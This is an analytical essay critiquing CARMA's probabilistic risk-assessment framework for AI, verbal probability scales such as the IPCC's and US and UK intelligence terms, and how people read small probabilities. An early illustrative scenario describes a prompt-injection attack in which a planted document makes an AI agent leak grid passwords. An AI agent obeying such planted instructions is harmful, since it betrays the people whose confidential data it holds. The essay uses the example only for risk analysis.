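In 2025, CARMA published a complete procedure for sorting the risks of an AI system into bands. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold and estimate how likely and harmful it would be. Assessors enter their bands in a spreadsheet, which converts them into risk levels from 0 to 9.

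### From a hazard to a report card

Assessors start with a list of the system's "aspects", which include its abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools it can use and the parts of society or nature it could harm. Quick assessments cover ten broad groups of aspects, and the deepest cover about 60 individual aspects. Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed and look for harms that would become possible. They consider harms from incompetence and harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want.

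They then write each harm as a scenario with a chain of causes. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files an AI agent consults. The agent reads it during routine work and sends confidential data to someone who shouldn't have it.

To see how the remaining steps work, suppose that the data include passwords for a power grid. Within a year, there is a 20% chance that someone plants such a document and a 30% chance that the agent then obeys it, so the chance of a leak is 6%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table:

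| What follows the leak | Chance, given a leak | Chance within the year | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10–200 million of losses, no deaths | 50% | 3% | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| A blackout that kills 20 to 699 people | 2% | 0.12% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A blackout that kills 700 to 39,999 people | 0.1% | 0.006% | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Assessors choose the severity and likelihood levels, and the spreadsheet looks up the risk level. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the result depends on them. The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects. A separate grid shows the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning. Assessors can also link scenarios to six kinds of damage to society, such as governance breakdown, which the report card shows on a radar chart.

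### The severity levels

| Level | Name | Deaths | Upper edge divided by lower edge | Example of an event at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | 20 | a bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | 35 | a plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | 57 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | 88 | the Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | 143 | the Second World War |
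| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | 16, with 8 billion people alive | a third world war |

The death thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. The first is 21, the second is 21 × 34 = 714, the third is 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on, with the results rounded. Wisakanto and colleagues chose widening bands to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society, and picked the starting point to give practical thresholds. They don't offer data on how such cascades grow, so the Fibonacci numbers are best seen as a convenient way to space the levels.

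Each level also has thresholds for other kinds of harm, and two of these look like typing errors. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the threshold for financial damage is $10 million for each death. Level 4 should therefore start at $400 billion, but the table has $40 billion. This means a disaster that costs $100 billion and kills nobody gets a 4, when the pattern implies a 3. The threshold for long-term unemployment rises from 300 people at level 1 to 12 million at level 4, then drops to 15,000 at level 5. As written, the table would class a system that put 20,000 people out of work for a year as an "extreme" harm.

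### The likelihood levels

Wisakanto and colleagues defend coarse likelihood bands partly on the grounds that failure statistics are missing and exact figures would suggest false precision. They would also rather examine many risks roughly than a few in detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. For global catastrophes, they argue that even probabilities far below 1% can imply large expected harm, so the exact figure matters less than whether the danger is plausible.

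These are good reasons not to demand point estimates, but they don't show that a factor of ten is the right width for a band. They are also hard to reconcile with CARMA's criticism that AI companies' safety policies reduce complex risks to overly simple categories. CARMA's own categories are better in one respect, because their numerical edges make it easier for others to challenge an estimate. But the final risk level no longer shows those edges. CARMA compares its approach to probability bounds analysis, but that method carries upper and lower limits through the whole calculation, while CARMA's spreadsheet replaces two ranges with a single digit.

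To help assessors choose a likelihood level, the framework includes reference examples. Seven of them involve dice, coins or cards, so anyone can calculate their odds:

| Level | Range | Reference example | Calculated odds | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | a six on one die | 1 in 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | a double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 | 4 |
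| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | a straight flush on the first deal | about 1 in 72,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | four of a kind | 1 in 4,165 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | a royal flush on the first deal | about 1 in 650,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 20 heads in a row | about 1 in 1.05 million | 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | none with dice, coins or cards | | |
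| 0 | 1 in a trillion or less | none with dice, coins or cards | | |

Four of the seven are in the wrong band. The straight flush and the four of a kind appear to have been swapped. The double sixes are harder to explain, because no number of them in a row fits level 6. The chance of one double six is 1 in 36, and the chance of two in a row is 1 in 1,296. Three sixes in a row on a single die would fit, at 1 in 216.

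An assessor who calculates a probability and looks up its band avoids these errors. But someone who judges a disaster about as unlikely as three double sixes, and so gives it a 6, overstates its likelihood by a factor of at least 47. For a harm of severity 3, this raises the risk level from 3 to 5.

Winning a major lottery jackpot with a single ticket is a reference example for level 1. That fits the UK's Lotto, where the chance is about 1 in 45 million, but in the American Powerball it is about 1 in 292 million, which falls in the gap between levels 1 and 0 and so isn't in any band.

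### How the risk levels rank harms

The spreadsheet uses this table to convert each pair of levels into a risk level:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
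| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk levels broadly follow expected deaths. From level 3 upwards, each level has roughly 20 to 90 times as many expected deaths, on average, as the level below, using the logarithmic midpoints of the bands. Where two harms are in the wrong order at their midpoints, their ranges overlap, so a harm that is certain to have fewer expected deaths than another never has a higher risk level.

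Some of the rankings are still doubtful. A harm of severity 3 and likelihood 8 scores 7, and its expected deaths range from 70 to 40,000. A harm of severity 5 and likelihood 5 scores 6, but its expected deaths range from 350 to 500,000. At the logarithmic midpoints, the lower-scoring harm has about eight times as many expected deaths. In the power grid example, the larger blackout also has a lower risk level than the smaller one but a higher range of expected deaths (0.042 to 2.4, compared with 0.024 to 0.84).

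This happens because one severity step often counts the same as one likelihood step. Severity 3 at likelihood 8, severity 4 at likelihood 7 and severity 5 at likelihood 6 all score 7. Each step from one combination to the next divides the likelihood by ten but multiplies the death threshold by 57 or 88.

Wisakanto and colleagues don't derive the risk levels from a formula, so it isn't clear whether they intended this. Expected deaths is only one way to compare harms, and there may be reasons to put the likelier harm first. A harm with a 50% chance of happening this year needs action now, while a 1-in-2,000 chance may leave time to learn more. A weaker reason is that assessors may have test results to support the 50% and little more than intuition to support the 1 in 2,000. It is weaker because a poorly supported estimate can be too low as well as too high.

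Many people would do the opposite and give the largest disasters more weight than their expected deaths imply, because humanity might not recover from them. The table partly does this at severity 6, where it usually takes a hundredfold drop in likelihood to lower the risk level by one. It would be strange to give extra weight to disasters that kill 500 million people and too little to those that kill 5 million. The ranking is also harder to defend because the paper's own case for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously relies on expected harm.

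The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that a risk analysis should not depend on the decision maker's preferences, and that attitudes to risk should enter only when someone makes the decision. By this standard, CARMA should show the range of expected deaths next to each risk level. Decision makers could then give extra weight to likely harms or to huge ones, and everyone would see that they had done so.

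The scale also doesn't distinguish between the most serious risks. Any global catastrophe with a chance of at least 1% scores 9, so cutting the chance from 60% to 2% wouldn't change the risk level. Splitting the top likelihood band wouldn't help unless CARMA also added risk levels above 9.

### How a team combines its estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend that a team carry out the assessment. Each member first makes an independent estimate. If the estimates differ significantly, the members compare their evidence and assumptions and can revise their numbers. This part is adapted from the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds after seeing the group's reasons. The members don't have to agree, and the team uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid underestimating the risk.

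Taking the highest estimate makes sense when one person has noticed a route to disaster that the others missed and can't fully convince them. An average would dilute that person's insight. But if the remaining differences are mostly random error, the highest estimate will usually be too high, and more so in a larger team. Suppose each member's error is independent and follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. The highest of two estimates is then typically about 1.9 times too high, the highest of five about 3.6 times and the highest of ten about 5.4 times. A ten-person team could therefore put a system in a higher band than a two-person team with the same evidence.

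The team also needs to apply the rule to each member's estimate as a whole. Suppose one member chooses severity 4 and likelihood 4, for a risk level of 4, and another chooses severity 3 and likelihood 7, for a risk level of 6. Combining the highest severity with the highest likelihood would give a risk level of 7, which is higher than either member's estimate.

Reporting only the highest estimate also hides how far apart the members' estimates were. The report card shows the same 7 whether everyone accepts it or one worried member chose it while the rest of the team chose 4. Printing the lowest and highest remaining estimates together would fix this with almost no extra work.

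### Why the report card shows the maximum

The report card also summarises scenarios by showing the maximum risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues chose maximums because averaging would let minor risks dilute a severe one.

The maximum score does not reflect how many risks a system has. Suppose system A has one scenario of severity 4 and likelihood 6, which scores 6 and has 40 to 35,000 expected deaths. System B has 100 separate scenarios of severity 4 and likelihood 5, each of which scores 5 and has 4 to 3,500 expected deaths. System B's total is 400 to 350,000 expected deaths, ten times system A's, but its maximum score is lower. If its assessors had treated the 100 scenarios as one, with a combined chance of about 1% to 10%, system B would have scored 7.

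The maximum also gives developers little credit for fixing moderate risks. If the developer of system B eliminated 99 of the 100 scenarios, the system would still score 5.

Adding up the scenarios can count the same harm more than once, because CARMA's categories overlap on purpose. Assessors might find the same cyberattack when they examine the system's autonomy, its knowledge of security and its access to tools. A sum would count that attack three times, while the maximum would be unaffected. The best solution is probably to report both the maximum and a total with duplicates removed.

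The grid that counts scenarios gives a reader some help. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, an overview on the PRA for AI project's website, recommends always reviewing the report card alongside the grid and the log. This is sound advice, but a busy executive or regulator may remember only the single number for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves warn that reducing an assessment to one number loses critical information.

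### Whether anyone has tested it

The framework is still at an early stage. PRA for AI's spreadsheet page lists version 0.9.1-alpha, from November 2024, as the current release, with the next version expected in June 2025 and a detailed case study upcoming. Searches found no later version, no completed assessment of a real AI system and no test of whether different assessors agree, although companies may have used the framework privately.

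Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework during its development. They liked that it breaks scenarios into steps and makes assessors document their uncertainty, and they suggested that assessors do calibration exercises first. This is useful feedback on the design, but it doesn't show whether two teams would give the same system the same risk level.

The developers acknowledge this weakness. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* mentions that subjective probabilities could make assessments inconsistent and that the predefined examples could anchor assessors' thinking. In a comparison of assessment methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate probabilistic risk assessment "high" as a proxy for safety but "low" for objectivity.

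A basic test would have several teams assess the same system separately and compare their bands before discussing them. If the teams disagreed widely, CARMA could find out whether the cause was the scenarios they chose, the severity levels or the likelihood levels. Agreement would be encouraging but would not prove the bands were right, because teams that all relied on the double-six example could choose the same wrong band. For common harms such as fraud, CARMA could also compare the teams' estimates with what happened over the following year.

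## Words tied to numerical ranges

Many readers of a risk assessment see only a word such as "low" or "unlikely", and even the people who agreed on that word may mean very different things by it. In March 1951, American intelligence officials told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate at the CIA, what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

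Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that this disturbed him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board had published 28 earlier estimates and may have only seemed to agree on those too. Even a wide band would have exposed the disagreement, because a member who thought the chance was 20% would not have signed a report that put it between 60% and 80%.

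Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a table of odds. They first attached numbers to 11 phrases, but found the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five categories, centred on 93%, 75%, 50%, 30% and 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take 12 points.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted, and one accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the words, and Kent agreed. He never got the table printed in every estimate. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supported his concern. It found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

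### Three published scales

Several organisations now publish a numerical range for each word, as Kent wanted. Words defined this way are called anchored verbal categories. American intelligence analysts who express a likelihood must use the terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI oversees the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a third scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

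| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
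| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The American ranges meet at their edges, so an estimate of exactly 5% could go in either of two categories. The British ranges have gaps between them. This avoids arguments about borderline cases, but leaves analysts with no word for an estimate of 7% or for an exactly even chance, which is how Irving and Christiano describe some of the gravest AI risks.

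The IPCC's ranges overlap on purpose. An outcome with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" at once, so "unlikely" sets an upper limit on the probability but no lower limit. The IPCC's earlier report *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* used separate ranges, with "unlikely" meaning 10% to 33%. Someone who learned the word from that report would wrongly conclude that a later "unlikely" ruled out a 2% chance. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the 2010 system had stayed in place despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

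All three organisations distinguish likelihood from confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. An analyst might have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a coup has a 50% chance of succeeding. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. The IPCC used to encourage this confusion by defining "very low confidence" as less than a 1 in 10 chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues now tell authors that confidence is not a probability.

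### The lowest category

These scales divide the middle of the probability range, where many political and military questions fall, more finely than the low end, where the worst risks might be. "Remote chance" on the UK yardstick covers everything from about 5% down to almost zero. The term therefore applies both to a 5% chance of human extinction, which means 400 million expected deaths, and to a 1-in-100,000 chance, which means 80,000.

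The UK Government treats differences within this category as important. A risk generally qualifies for its national security risk assessment if there is evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). That is 5,000 times less likely than the top of the "remote chance" category. The three lowest scores in the National Risk Register also fall within that category, as do all or part of eight of the nine likelihood levels in CARMA's framework.

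The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" is narrower but has the same problem, because it includes both 1-in-200 and 1-in-a-billion chances. Directive 203 has no term for a chance below 1%. An analyst could stretch "almost no chance" to cover it, but a reader who consulted the table would think the risk was at least 1%.

A bigger danger is that a reader looks up the word in the wrong table:

| Word | US intelligence | US military safety, example figures for an item's life | US civil aviation, per flight hour |
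|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 55–80% | 1–10% | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Remote | 1–5% | 0.0001–0.1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Improbable | 20–45% | below 0.0001% | 10⁻⁹ or less ("extremely improbable") |

An "improbable" event in an American intelligence report is at least 200,000 times as likely as an "improbable" failure under the American military's example figures. The two scales use different units of exposure, but a reader who saw only the word would not know which scale was meant. People come to AI risk from security, engineering and climate policy, and each group may bring its own definitions.

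### How readers interpret the words

Publishing a table does not ensure that anyone uses it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the official numerical range next to each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

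Without numbers in the sentence, 53% of best estimates were outside the official range, even though about half of these readers had access to the table. With numbers, the share fell to 41%. The typical reader took "very unlikely", which officially means below 10%, to mean 33% without numbers and 17% with them. For high probabilities, the misreadings were too low. A quarter of readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%, when it officially means more than 90%.

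The wording of the sentences may have added to the confusion. The researchers changed four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and three of those were double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, so the wording probably doesn't explain most of the result.

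*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger experiment that followed in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. Half the design followed the IPCC's practice of putting words in the text and a table alongside, and the other half put the range next to the word every time. The last column below, added for comparison, shows how often a number picked at random between 0% and 100% would fall in the official range.

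| Term | Official meaning | Answers in range, words and table | Answers in range, numbers beside words | Random picks in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Likely | above 66% | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% | 10% |
| Average | | 27% | 40% | 22% |

Readers who had the table did only slightly better than random picks. They may not have been guessing, since someone who always reads "unlikely" as 40% also misses the range every time. Printing the numbers helped most with the two extreme terms, where it about doubled the share of correct answers. It also made readers of different languages agree more closely. This matters for any report with an international audience, because *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's meanings much more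 than British readers' did.

Even when the sentence included the range, most answers were outside it. In every sample, answers erred toward 50%. Some of this may be noise, because a careless answer to a question about "very unlikely" has far more room to be too high than too low. Whatever the cause, if a developer writes that a disaster is "very unlikely" and means less than 10%, many people will think it means something like one in three.

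Budescu wants the IPCC to print a range with every term, narrow the range when the evidence allows, and move the boundaries closer to how people already use the words. When he and others drew new boundaries from one group's everyday usage and tested them on Australian and British readers, about 40% of answers matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the official ones. The first two proposals suit AI risk. The third would group an even wider range of low probabilities under one term, because most people use "very unlikely" more broadly than the IPCC does. Terms that match ordinary usage probably can't also separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

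The results for narrower ranges in the first experiment support the second proposal. When readers saw a narrow range next to a word, the lowest and highest values they gave both fell within the official limits 39% of the time, compared with 22% for readers who saw the full official range. Readers notice how wide a printed range is, so an assessor can use its width to show how good the evidence is.

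Not everyone at the IPCC accepted the need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, thought the existing terms worked because officials from 195 countries had understood them and none "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that the officials understood the terms in the same way. Nobody on Kent's board had objected to "serious possibility" either, because each member assumed the others meant the same thing by it.

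### How severity changes the meaning

People also read a probability word differently depending on how severe the event would be. Budescu and colleagues cite experiments by Patt and Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret such words differently from each other and that the difference varies with severity. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors about the same effect.

The severity of an AI outcome could push readers' interpretation of a probability word in either direction. Some readers may take "a small chance of extinction" to be larger than "a small chance of rain", because they assume that nobody would mention extinction unless the chance was worth worrying about. Others may expect writers to exaggerate the likelihood of terrible events, and so discount the word. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public would underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. If a word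 was chosen strictly from a table, readers who discount it end up with a number that is too low.

Severity can also affect the assessor's choice of word. Without a table of defined ranges, an assessor may naturally call a 1% chance of a wasted afternoon "low" and a 1% chance of a reactor meltdown in the next year "high". A reader cannot recover the 1% from either word.

A sentence can also give a different impression depending on whether it states the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. On the UK yardstick, "there is a remote chance that AI will kill everyone" and "AI will almost certainly not kill everyone" both put the chance of AI killing everyone at up to about 5%, but the second sounds far more reassuring. Kent noticed that calling a 30% chance "improbable" conveys a more negative attitude than the writer probably intends. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest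 giving both chances, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

### "Very low" and "low" in AI system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic rated overall alignment risk "very low" in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and misalignment risk "low" in its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5. Both "alignment risk" and "misalignment risk" refer to the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

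If Anthropic used the same scale for the same event in both cards, the risk went up, but the words don't show by how much. Even if each word stood for a tenfold band, the increase could be anything from negligible to almost a hundredfold.

If the categories overlap like the IPCC's, the estimate may not have changed. "Very unlikely" is part of "unlikely" on that scale, so an assessor who moves from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" might have weaker evidence and be making a more cautious claim. A rating could also change because the model is used more widely, even if the risk per task stays the same. And "overall alignment risk" and "misalignment risk" may not cover exactly the same harms.

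"Risk" is also ambiguous. If a "low risk" of catastrophe refers only to probability, that probability could be several percent. If it refers to probability and severity combined, the probability must be tiny, because the severity is so high.

Borrowing a definition from another field doesn't help. In ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), the lowest of Britain's five threat levels is also called "low" and means that an attack is "highly unlikely". If that phrase has the same range as on the UK yardstick, it means a chance of about 10% to 20%. Few people would be reassured by a 10% to 20% chance of losing control of an AI system. The levels also don't always differ in probability. The top two, "severe" and "critical", both mean that an attack is highly likely, and "critical" adds only that it may come soon.

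A developer could remove most of these ambiguities in two sentences, such as these, which use invented figures: "We estimate a 0.1% to 1% chance that this model will cause at least $1 billion of damage by acting against our instructions in its first year of release. Our estimate for the previous model was 0.01% to 0.1%, and the increase is mainly because more customers will let the new one work unsupervised." Unlike with the word "low", a reader could disagree with these estimates, compare them with another developer's, and ask after a year whether such damage had occurred.

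The European Union's Code of Practice accepts scores such as "moderate" and "critical", so a developer may have little legal reason to give numbers. Developers also have a commercial reason not to, since publishing "1%" would make worse headlines than publishing "low". But if most readers take "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance, a developer with good evidence for a much smaller number would benefit from publishing that number.

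### When there is no defensible range

The best case for using words alone comes from Kent, although he wanted numbers wherever the evidence allowed them. He thought that some important questions could not be given odds, for instance because a foreign government had not yet made up its mind. He reserved the word "possible" for these questions, without modifiers such as "just" or "serious". It meant that the event was neither certain nor impossible and that the analyst could say no more about its likelihood. If analysts used the word sparingly, it would alert readers to plan for the event.

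The IPCC similarly tells authors to give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the IPCC's six levels of knowledge, from a process that nobody understands well to one with a full probability distribution. At the lowest level, authors should describe the amount of evidence, how far experts agree, and what the outcome depends on. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". By this standard, an author with little evidence about AI takeover should not call it "very unlikely", even with a range attached.

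The UK Government gives the broader reason that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This is a good argument against 55%, but analysts can avoid false precision by giving a range, as the yardstick itself does. American agencies have also tried using percentages in their reports. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 that put percentages in two of its main product lines.

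The usual reply to Kent's rule is that someone will supply a number anyway. The State Department's planners had attached their own odds to "serious possibility" before they asked for Kent's. Kent also knew that when analysts declined to estimate, their superiors threatened to ask somebody who knew less. If the analyst is better informed than the reader, even a very wide range is probably better than leaving the reader to invent one.

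A range can also express ignorance. An assessor who has no idea whether a risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 can give both figures, and one who can defend only one bound can write "below 10%, and we can't say how far below". This seems better than "possible" whenever the assessor can rule something out. If the range covers nearly everything from 0% to 100%, Kent's "possible" with an explanation of what is unknown is just as informative.

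But this defence doesn't extend to "low" or "very low". An assessor who uses those words is claiming to know roughly how large the risk is, and anyone who knows that can give at least an upper limit. Assessors who don't know it should not use the words.

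## How people read logarithmic scales and very small probabilities

Printing a number next to a verbal label helps only if readers understand the number. People find very small probabilities hard to understand, and their estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude depending on how they are asked.

### One question in two formats

The clearest example for AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated threats to humanity and argued about them for four months. Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly in the UK and the US.

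It then surveyed people from that sample again, using a new format. They first saw ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After that, they had to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Median, first survey | Median, "1 in X" with examples | First divided by second |
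|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. On CARMA's scale, the AI estimate would drop from likelihood level 7 to level 1. The expected deaths it implies would fall from 160 million to about 270.

The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so its results can't show which change affected the answers. One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* thought the format was enough to affect them, because people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected the long list of rare events, and sensibly proposed testing this by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds for fairly common events only.

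There is already some evidence that the examples matter. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger said that his team repeated the survey without the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest number left.

### Whether either answer is a belief

Karger thinks the people who chose the lowest number may either have a poor sense of small probabilities or just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they are using "1 in 30 million" to mean "less likely than the things on your list" more than to give a measurement.

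Percentages have a similar problem at the low end. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Since 1% is the smallest whole percentage above zero, it is a natural choice for anyone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely. Such a person might have written 0.001% if they had thought of using decimals.

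One way to look for a belief behind the numbers is to check which of them fits people's other opinions. *Public opinion about existential risk* surveyed 395 people in the United States, who tended to think that the government should give more priority to preventing human extinction. That opinion fits their median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years, but fits poorly with 1 in 15 million, which comes to about 530 expected deaths worldwide over the rest of the century. However, the institute surveyed different people, and these 395 may have wanted more prevention because extinction would be so bad, whatever its probability.

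The same survey suggests that people don't choose their percentages at random. The medians were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 5% over 100 years would give 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500, so the medians are roughly consistent with one another. This shows that people can adjust an estimate for the length of the period, though the estimate they started from could still be the wrong order of magnitude.

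In the table, AI accounts for 40% of the total risk in the first format and 50% in the second, even though both risks are more than half a million times smaller in the second. These are medians of separate questions, so they don't have to be as consistent as one person's beliefs, but the respondents seem to have had a view about how AI compares with other dangers and no firm view about the size of either. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million should count as the public's estimate of AI risk.

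A list of risk bands also gives assessors a set of reference numbers, which can influence their estimates. On a scale that stops at "below 0.2%", like the UK's, an assessor who thinks an event is extremely unlikely will choose the bottom band. On CARMA's scale, which goes down to 1 in a trillion, the same assessor may choose a much lower number without knowing anything more. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggested asking people for the order of magnitude first and a finer estimate second. This could make small probabilities easier to think about, but the lowest number on the list would probably still affect the result. Researchers could test this by giving some people a list that ends at 1 in 1,000 and others one that ends at 1 in a billion.

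### Telling small risks apart

People often treat small probabilities as zero when they make decisions. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) cites a laboratory experiment in which many participants bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. But when people are asked to think about an unlikely event, they tend to give it too much weight, as the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris point out. Surveys about extinction prompt this kind of thinking, so they may produce higher probabilities than the ones people act on.

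Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested what people need to judge the size of a small risk. They gave people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant, with various comparisons, such as the risk of dying in a car accident, and checked whether people could judge how safe different plants were. The probability alone was not enough for people to make this judgment. The researchers concluded that people need fairly rich context, especially comparison scenarios that are at known points on the probability scale and evoke people's own feelings of risk.

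Some quantities mean little to people who see them alone, because they don't know what counts as a lot. Psychologists say these quantities have low evaluability. Someone told that a plant has a 1-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident may agree that this sounds safe, but would have agreed just as readily if the figure had been 1 in 100,000. The difference becomes obvious when people see the two risks side by side, or know where the risk of driving to work falls between them.

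Strong emotion can make people even less sensitive to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment on how much people would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The probability mattered less to them than to people facing a less emotional loss. Human extinction is far more dreadful than a brief shock, so readers may respond to "a chance of extinction" in much the same way whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%.

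Comparisons can help, but only if they use the same exposure unit. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of 1 in 50,000. But if his figure covers an 80-year lifetime, the chance in a single year is about 1 in 4 million, and her first guess would have been correct for a year. She may have learned as much from the comparison about which period he meant as about how dangerous bees are.

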